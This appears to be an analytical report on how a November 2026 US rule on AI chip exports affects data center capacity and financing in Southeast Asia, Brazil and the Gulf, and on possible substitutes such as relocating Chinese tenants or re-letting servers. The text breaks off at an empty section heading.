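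About two thirds of China's rentals abroad are in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero. Outside the region, she mentions ByteDance's data centers in Finland and deals in Japan that are already under review. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the evidence for rentals in third countries solid and says that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It has much less information about rentals inside the United States and suspects that Chinese companies avoid them because Washington can more easily collect intelligence there.

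### Chips, packaging and memory

AI chips remain scarce worldwide, with demand still exceeding supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026, updated in November). Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales of computing power double about every nine months and that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chip, the TPU, rose by about 65% in one recent quarter, to roughly 800,000. Slower growth in demand alone could therefore end the shortage.

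Three inputs limit how many AI chips manufacturers can make: advanced wafers to cut into processors, packaging lines to join the processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the supply chain as increasingly strained and estimates how much of each input the leading chip designers use. Its figures run from early 2024 to the end of 2025, so they cannot show whether the strain had eased by late 2026.

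Memory prices in 2026 suggest a shortage. China's chip exports rose 96% in value in the first half of the year, to $177 billion, and James (2026), in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, attributes part of the increase to surging memory prices. But the average chip in those figures was worth about a dollar, so they describe the market for ordinary chips. A shortage of ordinary memory is only indirect evidence about the supply of the specialized memory that AI chips use.

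The US government's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China depends on whether chips are scarce, but the government has published no test for scarcity. According to the Institute for Progress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never explained how to assess whether a sale leaves fewer chips for American customers. The institute estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

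Export controls make the worldwide shortage of computing capacity more severe in China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that a lack of computing power is holding back Chinese AI companies, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as China's entire AI industry.

### Powered space, vacancy and prices

Data center space with power can be scarce in one country and plentiful in another, because grid connections can't be moved between countries. In the United States, the main evidence of a shortage comes from buyers, such as the Microsoft and Amazon executives who said that limited space and power held back their companies, and from the long waits for grid connections that the Institute for Progress and RAND describe.

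The growth of chip sales gives an idea of how fast developers must build. Computing power sold per quarter grows 2.5 times a year. Nvidia's chips become about 1.64 times as powerful each year and use about 1.05 times as much electricity, on the trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. The electricity that each quarter's new chips require therefore grows by:

2.5 × 1.05 ÷ 1.64 ≈ 1.6 times a year

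To keep up with chip production, developers have to add about 60% more powered space each year than they added the year before. If they add less, powered space becomes the scarce input, even when chip factories run at full capacity. The estimate is rough because it applies Nvidia's trends to all AI chips, and companies can free some space by removing old servers.

American developers seem to have come fairly close to that pace, since the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. Buyers probably would not have kept ordering at that rate if most of the chips had gone into storage. But customs records show only when chips arrive, not when they start running. Rapid growth also doesn't show that the United States has spare space for chips that a restriction keeps out of Malaysia.

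In China, by contrast, export restrictions limit the supply of chips, but Everlyn and colleagues describe the country as largely free of power constraints. They say that developers there routinely finish 100-megawatt sites in under 12 months. China's power grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. Data center vacancy is high, and developers compete hard on price.

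Yet the same report says that China is short of AI capacity. The industry first served small customers who rent a few racks each, and it built too much space of that kind. Large AI tenants need a different kind of space, and new AI data centers in China fill up quickly. A national vacancy rate combines the two markets, so a high rate doesn't mean that a company with 10,000 chips can easily find space for them. Published estimates of the size of the Chinese market also differ by a factor of 15.

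Prices could show whether chips or data center space with power is in short supply. Garcia Herrero lists GPU rental rates first among the signs to watch in Southeast Asia, but these rates rise when either is scarce. Comparing the resale price of uninstalled chips with the rent for empty powered space would help identify the cause. High chip prices and low rents would suggest a shortage of chips, and the reverse would suggest a shortage of space.

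### Signs of weaker finance

Some companies that build or rent data centers had less money to spare in 2026. In the second quarter, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and all three spent more cash than they brought in, for the first time on record. Everlyn and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence of strong demand, but it also means the three companies depend more on savings or borrowing to keep building.

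In Southeast Asia, the November rule has frightened investors. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks have paused loans for projects with Chinese tenants and that the operators of these sites are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Dell and Supermicro, two large server makers, have reportedly told customers in the region that they cannot ship servers already on order. Garcia Herrero adds that US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data center operators and are considering selling all four.

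Market data don't show whether an operator is selling chips because it has too few customers or because of a new rule. The timing of the sales suggests that the rule is the cause. If so, the chips should sell quickly and at good prices elsewhere, unless buyers need a licence that BIS is slow to grant. Low prices would be harder to interpret, since they could reflect either weak demand or the legal risk of buying hardware with a disputed history.

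In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of AI computing but could slow data center construction and disrupt investment from Gulf states. Disrupted investment would leave less money for new data center space with power, both in the Gulf and in the countries where Gulf funds invest.

### Which input is scarce in which region

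| Region | Input that is probably scarce | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Powered space at many sites, with chips also tight | Statements by large buyers, waits for grid connections | Moderate |
| China | Advanced chips, and to some extent halls suited to AI | Fast construction, high vacancy, little AI computing power per gigawatt | High for chips |
| Southeast Asia | Chips, since November 2026 | Reports of halted shipments | Moderate, and only for the first weeks of the rule |
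| Europe, Japan and other allies | Unclear | Regional totals that don't separate AI from other uses | Low |
| Gulf, Latin America and Africa | Unclear | Few counts of working AI capacity | Low |

The entry for China is the most certain because several kinds of evidence agree and export controls are an obvious cause. In Southeast Asia, sellers' reluctance to ship may have replaced, within days, whatever limited growth before 19 November. Because a rule caused that reluctance, it could end just as quickly if BIS grants licences promptly.

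The American entry matters most for world capacity, but it is less certain. If the United States is short of powered space, chips that sellers withhold from Malaysia or Thailand will be hard to install in the United States. They could still go to Europe or Japan, but the public data for those places are too coarse to show whether there is room. It is therefore uncertain how much of the capacity that Southeast Asia loses will be built elsewhere, and how soon.

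## Case evidence from Southeast Asia, Brazil and the Gulf

The countries affected by US chip restrictions had different things at stake in November 2026. Malaysia had approved far more data centers than developers had built. Brazil had one very large Chinese project under construction, while Singapore was exposed mainly through its companies and banks. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not among the five countries named in the November rule, and they had negotiated access to chips directly with the US government.

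### Malaysia before the rule

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 4 November that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, Mustaffa reports. Most of that capacity can't be running, because Everlyn and colleagues expect all of Asia and the Pacific outside China to have only about 15,000 megawatts at the end of 2026. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the 117 as approved projects, so the minister's figure is probably the electricity they would draw if developers finished and filled them all.

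Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for cooling and other losses gives an idea of how much computing that would be:

23,500 megawatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 16,800 megawatts of IT power

16,800 megawatts ÷ 1.2 kilowatts per H100 ≈ 14 million H100s

Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents. Malaysia would need a very large share of them to fill even half of its approved data center space with AI servers.

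Malaysia's approved data center investment also falls short of the estimated cost of its approved capacity. The country has approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($95 billion) of data center investment since 2021, according to *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble* (Latiff and Kok, 2026). At Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for the building, land and utilities, the approved 16,800 megawatts would cost about $200 billion, excluding chips. Building in Malaysia may be cheaper, and some approvals may cover only a project's first phase. Still, the gap suggests that many of the approved megawatts lacked firm funding.

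Much of the investment is also recent. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data center and cloud computing projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35.2% of all the investment it approved in that period. That is roughly a third of the data center total since 2021, if both figures count the same kinds of project. Few of the data centers approved in 2026 can be running yet.

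Contracted capacity is much smaller than approved capacity. Structure Research put contracted capacity in Johor, Malaysia's main hub, at more than 2,300 megawatts, about a tenth of the capacity approved nationally. Some of the contracted space is also unfinished, but construction was under way. Latiff and Kok report that data center projects helped Malaysia's construction sector grow by 6% in the third quarter of 2026.

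These differences affect any estimate of the capacity lost to the rule, which is the difference between what developers build under it and what they would have built without it. Approvals are a poor guide to what they would have built. If developers never build half of the 23,500 megawatts, it would be wrong to count all 11,750 megawatts as lost to US restrictions, because much of that capacity might not have been built anyway.

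### Who paid for the boom

Southeast Asian developers depend on banks much more than American ones do. Garcia Herrero finds that in the United States, large technology companies built 48% of live capacity for themselves and paid for it with their own cash, bonds and private credit. In Southeast Asia, the self-built share is 16%. The other 84% belongs to owners who rent out space and rely mainly on bank loans.

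Groups of banks have lent $48 billion to data centers in the region since 2023. Her data give the following breakdown:

| Lenders | Share of syndicated loans | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian banks | 31% | $14.9 billion |
| European banks | 19% | $9.1 billion |
| Chinese banks | 12% | $5.8 billion |
| Others and unidentified | 38% | $18.2 billion |

The table probably understates the role of Chinese banks. Garcia Herrero adds that 15 of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly for data centers in the region. That pledge is more than three times the $5.8 billion in the table, so the $48 billion total must exclude most of it. If the loan doesn't overlap with the financing in the table, including it raises the total to about $77.5 billion and the Chinese share to about 32%. But ByteDance may not have drawn the full amount, and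 a loan to a tenant may pay for servers instead of buildings.

Loans to projects with more than 80% of their revenue linked to China came to only $3.6 billion. Garcia Herrero attributes the low figure to scarce data, so it doesn't show that the banks have little at risk.

A data center can become unable to repay its lender well before it loses most of its tenants. Suppose it earns $150 million a year in rent, net of running costs, and owes $100 million a year in loan payments. If tenants that pay 40% of the rent leave, the owner has $90 million and can't cover the payments. A bank that made a loan because of a long contract with a Chinese tenant therefore has good reason to recheck the tenant's legal position.

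Lenders also face legal risks under General Prohibition 10. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a bank whose export loan is secured by money that the borrower's customers owe. Even without handling any chips, the bank could be liable if it knows that the customers' business breaks the rules.

Owners face different risks depending on where they are based. The two largest China-linked operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten biggest data center companies and are tied to China mainly through ByteDance. Garcia Herrero expects such operators to lose out both because their main tenants now trigger a licence requirement and because the operators themselves don't qualify for the American exemption.

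US private equity firms are considering selling four of the ten largest operators. An operator with an American ultimate parent can receive chips without the five-country licence, but it would lose that advantage if a Malaysian or Japanese buyer took it over. The rule therefore probably makes these companies worth less to non-American buyers than to American ones.

### The fall in share prices

Share prices fell on 17 November, the first trading day in Asia after BIS announced the rule. Latiff and Kok report that YTL Power, a Malaysian utility that works with Nvidia on AI data centers, fell nearly 10%, and its parent company 8%. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that two smaller contractors, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, were each down more than 19% at their lowest point of the day. The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure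 with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026) reports that five stocks fell far enough to trigger a suspension of same-day short selling. Losses were smaller in Singapore, where the chip equipment supplier Frencken fell 3.9% and the chip-testing company AEM fell 2.9%.

A share price shows what investors expect, and a single fall fits many different expectations:

fall in price ≈ chance of a bad outcome × value lost if it happens

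A 10% fall in YTL Power's share price could mean that investors saw a 50% chance of the company losing a fifth of its value, or a 20% chance of it losing half. Neither estimate can be converted into megawatts of data center capacity, especially since the company also sells electricity and water.

Investors may also have marked down some shares before 17 November, because companies in the region were already preparing for closer scrutiny. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, was under investigation over possible diversion of chips to China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a Megaspeed affiliate ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a YTL data center in Johor. Part of the fall in YTL's shares may reflect that connection rather than the rule's effect on data centers generally.

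The losses outside the region are more informative about world capacity. Shares in several Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers fell by more than 5%, including Delta Electronics, which makes power equipment, and two makers of cooling systems. If investors had expected every blocked data center to be built elsewhere, these shares should have fallen little, because the companies could sell the same equipment to the new site. The falls therefore hint that investors expected some construction to be cancelled or at least delayed. This evidence is weak, because one day's prices also reflect the general mood about AI shares.

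### Lenders and signed capacity

Banks reacted within days, and their caution could eventually stop projects that the rule allows. Machado da Costa (2026) reports in *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* that by 23 November the restrictions had affected a $480 million financing linked to ByteDance in Asia. That amount is 1% of what banks have lent to the region's data centers since 2023. Other loans have probably stalled unreported, but the known cases don't amount to a general withdrawal of credit.

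Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, gave Mustaffa a similar account. "Capital has not fled the market, but has become more selective," he said, adding that projects with many Chinese customers or no clear way to comply could struggle to find money. Analysts at Malaysia's MBSB Bank expected longer licensing and customer checks at sites that depend on Chinese AI companies or on unclear GPU rental arrangements. Data centers that mainly run shopping and social media services may be safer. Both assessments fit the terms of the rule, but neither includes an estimate of how many projects are in trouble.

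An unnamed person in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data center project gave Mustaffa a much larger estimate, saying that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. The number is less alarming given the source's explanation that operators may have signed contracts for large amounts of electricity before they had customers, with about half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. They did so to fix the price of power, and the profit from a good price could exceed the penalty for not using the power.

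If that is right, some of the signed capacity was only an option to build. An operator that reserved 200 megawatts might always have expected to use 120 and pay the penalty on the rest. Cancelling the other 80 after November would look like an effect of the rule, although no computing power was lost. The estimate of one half also seems to assume that the whole Chinese share disappears and nobody replaces it. It is better treated as one former insider's rough upper limit than as a forecast.

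Malaysian projects had other problems before the rule. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) describes an industry already facing questions over financing and returns. The government imposes strict environmental conditions on data centers, and people in Johor worry about pylons, noise and property values. A developer that was short of money, grid power or water in October may now blame the United States for a cancellation that would have happened anyway. A cancellation caused by the rule may also be blamed on poor returns, if that is the reason a bank worried about chip licences gives the developer.

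Three weeks is too short to see any effect on construction. Even a developer that finishes a 100-megawatt site in 12 months, as some do in China, completes only about 6% of its schedule in that time. Workers may keep building a hall for months after its future tenant has lost access to chips, because stopping also costs money. A pause in lending now would reduce capacity in 2027 or 2028.

Several deadlines in early 2027 give banks and developers a reason to wait before cancelling anything. Garcia Herrero notes that the trade truce between the United States and China ends on 10 January, and talks before then could change the rule. BIS takes comments until 19 January, and operators with large Chinese tenants need licences by 17 February. A bank that waits until March to decide loses little and can take into account what happens by these dates.

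The only immediate physical change was in shipments. Nvidia halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and it was unclear how long the halt would last, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Malaysia's server imports, one of the signs Garcia Herrero suggests watching, will therefore almost certainly fall in November and December. Whether they recover once BIS starts deciding on licences will be more useful evidence.

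### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore has relatively few AI chips, but its economy depends heavily on the trade around them. In August the government raised its 2026 growth forecast from 2–4% to 4.5–5.5%, citing the AI boom. Chinese companies have also set up offices there to reduce their exposure to tension with the United States, and Singaporean banks are among the region's main data center lenders. Measures of Singapore's data center capacity leave out most of this activity.

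The Singaporean government responded cautiously to the new US rules. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) quotes a joint ministry statement that the government was exploring with US officials "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". Garekar expects the exemption for American companies to create two tiers of data center operator in Singapore. Because the country's computing power could keep growing under American ownership, "trusted access" mainly affects who will own it.

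Thailand's figures show the same gap between investment and power capacity as Malaysia's. The table uses the totals that Latiff and Kok report, with Malaysia's demand converted to IT power as above.

| | Malaysia | Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 117 | 42 |
| IT power | about 16,800 megawatts | 3,400 megawatts |
| Investment | $95 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Investment per gigawatt | about $5.7 billion | about $6.6 billion |

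The figure for both countries is about half the $12 billion that Epoch AI gives for a building without chips. Thailand's 3,400 megawatts, as of February, therefore probably included a lot of capacity that developers had not yet paid for. Thai capacity is about as closely linked to China as Malaysian capacity is, so lenders will probably ask similar questions about Thai projects.

There is less evidence for Indonesia than for the other countries. Latiff and Kok give only the size of its data center market, $2.81 billion in 2025. If that figure is annual sales, it can't be compared with investment totals that cover several years. Indonesian buyers now need licences, as buyers in the other countries do, but there is too little information to say which projects depend on them.

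### Brazil: a loan that stopped and a building site that did not

The clearest case so far is a 300-megawatt data center at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern Brazilian state of Ceará. It is set to be ByteDance's largest outside China. Omnia, a Brazilian developer, began building it early in 2026, and ByteDance has a contract to buy its capacity. According to Folha de S.Paulo's *Data center da ByteDance no Brasil enfrenta restrição dos EUA* (2026), a Bloomberg story from 3 December, a group of banks including BNP Paribas, Citigroup, Santander and two large Chinese banks began seeking lenders around September for a $1.2 billion loan to Omnia.

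The banks planned to close the loan in November and had almost done so when BIS announced the rule. Some banks that had already approved their share suspended their commitments and will have to repeat their internal reviews of regulatory and customer risk. Construction has not stopped.

The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks, but the timing it describes makes a general loss of interest in data centers an unlikely explanation. The loan was close to completion, and the interruption followed the announcement. The rule has delayed the loan but has not yet stopped any capacity from being built. The developer broke ground months before the loan was ready, so it must have had other funds to start with.

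At Epoch AI's rates, 300 megawatts of IT power would cost about $11.4 billion, with $3.6 billion for the building and $7.8 billion for the chips and other hardware. Folha de S.Paulo puts the project at $10 billion, so that figure probably includes the servers. The stalled loan would cover about a third of the building's estimated cost, but ByteDance would have little use for the building without the hardware.

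ByteDance might avoid part of the rule. It has said that the site will serve only TikTok, in markets outside the United States, Europe, China and Brazil, and the developers did not design it for training AI models. Folha de S.Paulo mentions a possible exception for less advanced technology that social media companies often use. But the exception for recommender systems depends on what the chips do, and it leaves Brazil's separate licence requirement in place. The result depends on who buys the controlled chips:

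- If Omnia buys them, it needs a licence because it is a Brazilian company in one of the five countries.
- If ByteDance buys them, the headquarters test applies, and BIS presumes that it will refuse such applications outside China.
- If an American company buys them and rents them to ByteDance only for recommendations, it may need no licence, provided that the seller reports the transaction.

This explains why Machado da Costa reported that the exception does not guarantee chips for Ceará. For the same reason, the rule could push a Chinese company to rent from an American cloud provider in Brazil. Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, told Bloomberg that Chinese investment in Brazilian data centers would become more complex but not impossible, since sellers can still apply for licences.

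ByteDance's later plans may be more vulnerable than the site under construction. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) reports that, only days before the rule, the company was looking for a developer for a second phase at Pecém that would be larger than the first. It had also held early talks about a separate site to serve Brazilian customers. ByteDance has hardly begun these plans, so it would lose little by dropping them. The first phase alone equals about 15% of Latin America's data center capacity, so ByteDance's decisions alone could noticeably change the region's growth.

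Brazil had otherwise become more attractive to builders. Ceará has plentiful wind and solar power, tax incentives for serving customers abroad, and a large undersea cable hub in Fortaleza. In September President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed a law suspending taxes on imported data center equipment, and after winning re-election in October he promised to speed up investment. These changes should have increased construction, so even if Brazil's capacity grows in 2027, it might have grown faster without the rule.

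The rule also affects projects with no connection to China. The Brazilian government plans to spend about 1 billion reais ($180 million) on computing for AI research. At Epoch AI's hardware cost, that would buy servers equivalent to roughly 5,700 H100s. Queiroz (2026) notes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the purchase could now need US approval. The rule makes no exception for public institutions. Queiroz adds that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil. Refusing approval would reduce Brazil's computing power without taking any from a Chinese company, so it would be hard to defend as a limit on remote access.

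### The Gulf: licences first, buildings later

Southeast Asian companies borrowed and built when most buyers there needed no licence. Saudi and Emirati companies had known since 2023 that they would need one, so they could plan around the requirement and their governments could bargain over it.

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and American companies were to help run it. The White House said the UAE would also pay for data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. In the same week Nvidia and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced plans for up to 500 megawatts over five years, beginning with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

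The US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent, in November 2025. About six months had passed since the announcements. If each chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts with its share of the server and surrounding equipment, the approvals compare with the plans as follows:

35,000 chips × 2 kilowatts ≈ 70 megawatts of IT power

70 megawatts ÷ 5,000 megawatts ≈ 1.4% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus

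70 megawatts ÷ 500 megawatts ≈ 14% of Humain's five-year plan

The first figure understates how much of the campus could get chips, because American companies there could seek their own licences. But it shows how large the gap can be between an announced agreement and permission to install hardware. Washington can also keep approving chips in small batches, which gives it a say at each stage of construction.

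Morgan Lewis notes that the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for licences in Middle Eastern countries that could not have reached the highest level of access under the AI Diffusion Rule. The firm sees this as part of a pattern in which ideas from that rule survived in individual deals. The Gulf states went from a published cap on chips to a negotiated amount. They could get more chips this way, but banks and tenants had no published formula for predicting how many.

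An export licence allows chips to be shipped, but it doesn't guarantee that a data center will open on time. The developers of the Abu Dhabi campus planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, which depended on power, cooling and construction as much as on chips. The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz was another possible cause of delay. If a Gulf site opens late, its licence dates alone won't show whether export controls were responsible. An auditor would also need to know whether the chips arrived before or after the halls had power.

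The Gulf's experience suggests what slow licensing might cost in Southeast Asia. Suppose a Malaysian developer has finished a building with 100 megawatts of IT power and waits six months for chips. At Epoch AI's rate, the building cost $1.2 billion. If the developer's financing costs 8% a year, the wait costs $48 million, and the world loses 50 megawatt-years of computing if nobody else has room for the chips. Routine licences may take less time than the first approvals under a new diplomatic agreement. Even so, the 90 days that BIS gave operators with Chinese tenants is only half the time G42 and Humain waited.

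Southeast Asian countries also have less to bargain with. The UAE could offer to finance data centers in the United States, which few governments can match. In Malaysia's immediate response, Johari told operators to comply and said he would ask US officials to clarify how licensing works and what services operators may provide to third parties. According to AsiaOne, he also said he had seen no evidence of tenants in Malaysia illegally reexporting chips. Singapore's request for "trusted access" is closer to the Gulf approach, but its ministries mentioned no investment in return.

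## Evidence on substitutes: other countries, other tenants and Chinese chips

When a data center loses its chips or its Chinese customers, substitutes may fill the gap. Chinese companies can rent in another country, other customers can take over the servers they leave, and operators can install Chinese chips instead of American ones. The November 2026 rule is less than three weeks old, so most of the evidence concerns plans and capacity that existed before it, but it still allows a rough comparison with what the rule could displace. Chinese companies rent an estimated 640,000 H100-equivalents abroad, about 430,000 of them in Southeast Asia.

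### Chinese demand in other countries

The largest documented Chinese project in Europe is a data center that the developer Hyperco is building for TikTok in Kouvola, Finland. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨TikTok從芬蘭新數據中心獲150兆瓦容量*, TikTok will get 150 megawatts there. Hyperco began building the first 50 megawatts in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2027. A second phase will add the other 100. In April 2026 TikTok announced another Finnish site, in Lahti. Both sites are part of Project Clover, a €12 billion program to secure the data of TikTok's users in the EU.

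If the 150 megawatts include cooling and other losses, Kouvola could hold this many H100s:

150 megawatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 107 megawatts of IT power

107 megawatts ÷ 1.2 kilowatts per H100 ≈ 89,000 H100s

That is about a fifth of what Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, and the first phase is about 7%. But TikTok probably doesn't plan to fill the site with AI chips. At Epoch AI's rates, the building would cost about $1.3 billion and the AI hardware another $2.8 billion, while TikTok announced a €1 billion investment. That budget suits a data center that mostly stores and processes user data. Hyperco also broke ground 14 months before the rule, so Kouvola is not an example of Chinese demand leaving Southeast Asia.

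An operator that moved to Finland or Japan would avoid the five-country licence requirement, because neither country is on the list. It would still be subject to the remote-access requirement, which BIS applies to data centers "wherever located".

TikTok will become a tenant at the Kouvola site once it is operating, according to Newsring's *TikTok construiește un centru de date uriaș în Finlanda* (2026). On paper, BIS is more likely to license controlled chips that TikTok rents there than chips it brings itself. Neither license requirement covers ordinary servers, which may be all that TikTok wants there.

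A smaller Norwegian contract is better evidence of Chinese demand for advanced chips in Europe. According to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026), ByteDance rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips from Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, and provided nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales. Even 2,304 of the slower H100 chips would total 36 million TPP, three times the threshold in the November rule.

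Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance signed through a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring. Using a subsidiary makes no difference under the headquarters test, but it makes such contracts hard to count. Nscale's filing for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer. Other cloud companies may also have Chinese customers that outsiders can't recognise, so the documented European capacity is a minimum.

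Less is known about Japan. Garcia Herrero gives neither the size of the deals under review there nor the names of the companies.

Three people told Reuters that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China because they feared that the scandal around Jensen Huang would lead to tighter restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The report appeared on 12 November, four days before BIS announced the rule. Contracts signed in that rush may have helped the companies little, because the 90-day period for existing services applied only to services that had already begun.

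Some demand could stay below the threshold if companies divided it among many sites. To replace all of their Southeast Asian rentals this way, Chinese companies would need about 570 separate contracts for 760 H100s each, and no company could use linked data centers. This is impractical for training a large model but more practical for inference (running a finished model for users), because separate sites can serve different users. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, mainly wanted inference capacity when it approached European data centers, although it also asked about training clusters.

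New space in Europe and Japan will take years to build, and Chinese companies will have to compete for it. Hyperco needs at least 15 months for its first 50 megawatts in Kouvola, Finland. Google and Microsoft are expanding in Finland too, and together with TikTok they have committed over $30.2 billion (Hong, 2026, *Meet the data center capital of Europe*). Kevin Guan of Bridge Data Centres, one of ByteDance's main landlords in Southeast Asia, said, "There are physical limits to how quickly you can build data centers at scale" (Tsui, 2026, *Developers are rethinking data center design*).

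If Chinese tenants moved from Johor to Kouvola or Tokyo with BIS's approval, third countries as a group would have as much computing power as before. Less of it would be outside the West, and European or Japanese companies would own more of it. So far there is no sign of a large-scale move. The same licence requirement applies at the destination, so a company that expects a refusal in Malaysia has little reason to expect approval in Finland.

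### Other customers for the same capacity

Asian data centers began looking for replacement customers within days of the rule. Ronit Jain, who runs the New York company Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that specialised AI cloud companies in the region had excess capacity meant for Tencent and other Chinese customers. "They're trying to broker it into the US," Jain said (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). The sellers were also approaching customers in Western Europe. The servers would stay in Asia, and the new customers would use them remotely.

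Liquid Compute's price index is the first numerical evidence of how easily new users take up this capacity. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, when it was $4.55.

A 7% cut costs an operator as much as leaving its chips empty for 25 days in a year:

($7.72 − $7.19) ÷ $7.72 × 365 days ≈ 25 days

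An operator that loses a Chinese customer should therefore accept the lower price if it would otherwise wait more than about a month for a one-year contract. The price suggests a modest surplus that other customers can absorb rather than a collapse in demand. But the period over which the price fell began more than two weeks before BIS announced the rule, so the rule may not explain the whole fall. The evidence also comes from one company, which is building an exchange for computing power and benefits when sellers look for buyers. Jain declined to name any seller or buyer, so there is no documented case of another customer replacing a Chinese one.

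Waiting times for new hardware give customers a reason to take the Asian capacity. Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive and GB300 orders 14 to 26 weeks. An American company that rents installed B300s in Singapore can start at least half a year earlier than one that orders its own.

Nscale's history is also encouraging for operators that depend on one Chinese customer. Morales reports that the ByteDance contract helped Nscale win deals worth billions of dollars with Microsoft and Anthropic. The same company could therefore attract both Chinese and American customers, although the deals don't show that an American customer took over ByteDance's chips.

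EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Nscale's agreements with Chinese companies include a plan for Tencent to lease capacity with about 6,000 GB300 chips at an Indonesian site. At about 2 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 12 megawatts. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), the information comes from people who spoke to the Financial Times, and the agreements are at different stages.

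If Nscale replaced Tencent with an Indonesian bank or a Japanese carmaker, it would no longer need a remote-access licence. It would still need a five-country licence for any chips it had not yet received, because it is British. If an American company leased the space and brought its own GB300s, neither requirement would apply. The effect of the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers therefore depends on whether the new tenant brings its own chips or uses Nscale's.

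| What the replacement does in Malaysia | US-headquartered company | Malaysian or Japanese company |
|---|---|---|
| Rents time on installed chips | No new licence | No new licence |
| Buys the installed servers | No licence, if the seller reports | Five-country licence |
| Leases empty space and brings new chips | No licence, if the seller reports | Five-country licence |

The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). That is a small burden for a large cloud company. The table applies only if the replacement doesn't rent the capacity on to Chinese companies. The first row is the most likely way for local companies to benefit, because they can rent servers that are already running, without asking BIS for anything. There is little evidence yet that they are doing so, and a local company that wants to own chips is at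 a disadvantage against an American company bidding for the same servers.

American cloud companies were already expanding in Malaysia in September, with Microsoft and Google driving the next wave of AI capacity there, according to *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026). They could take over finished space faster than they could build their own, if it suits their servers. Garcia Herrero considers their willingness to do so one of the main signs to watch.

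A separate US policy could keep them away. In November President Trump announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas, and analysts describe a proposed tax. The government has not settled the details or the timetable. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that large US cloud companies could move about 36% of their overseas capacity home, and that this would affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Together, the two percentages imply how much of the pipeline belongs to those companies:

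10% ÷ 36% ≈ 28%

Kenanga thinks a complete withdrawal unlikely, because some services must run close to their users, some countries restrict where data can go, and the United States is short of electricity. The November rule makes American companies the easiest replacements for Chinese tenants in Malaysia, but the proposed tax would make the country less attractive to those companies. If both policies worked as intended, Malaysia could lose Chinese tenants without gaining enough American ones to replace them.

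For servers that are already installed, re-letting is the fastest substitute, and it keeps them running where they are. Space that is still empty will be filled only if American companies want it or BIS grants licences to other companies.

### Chinese chips in China

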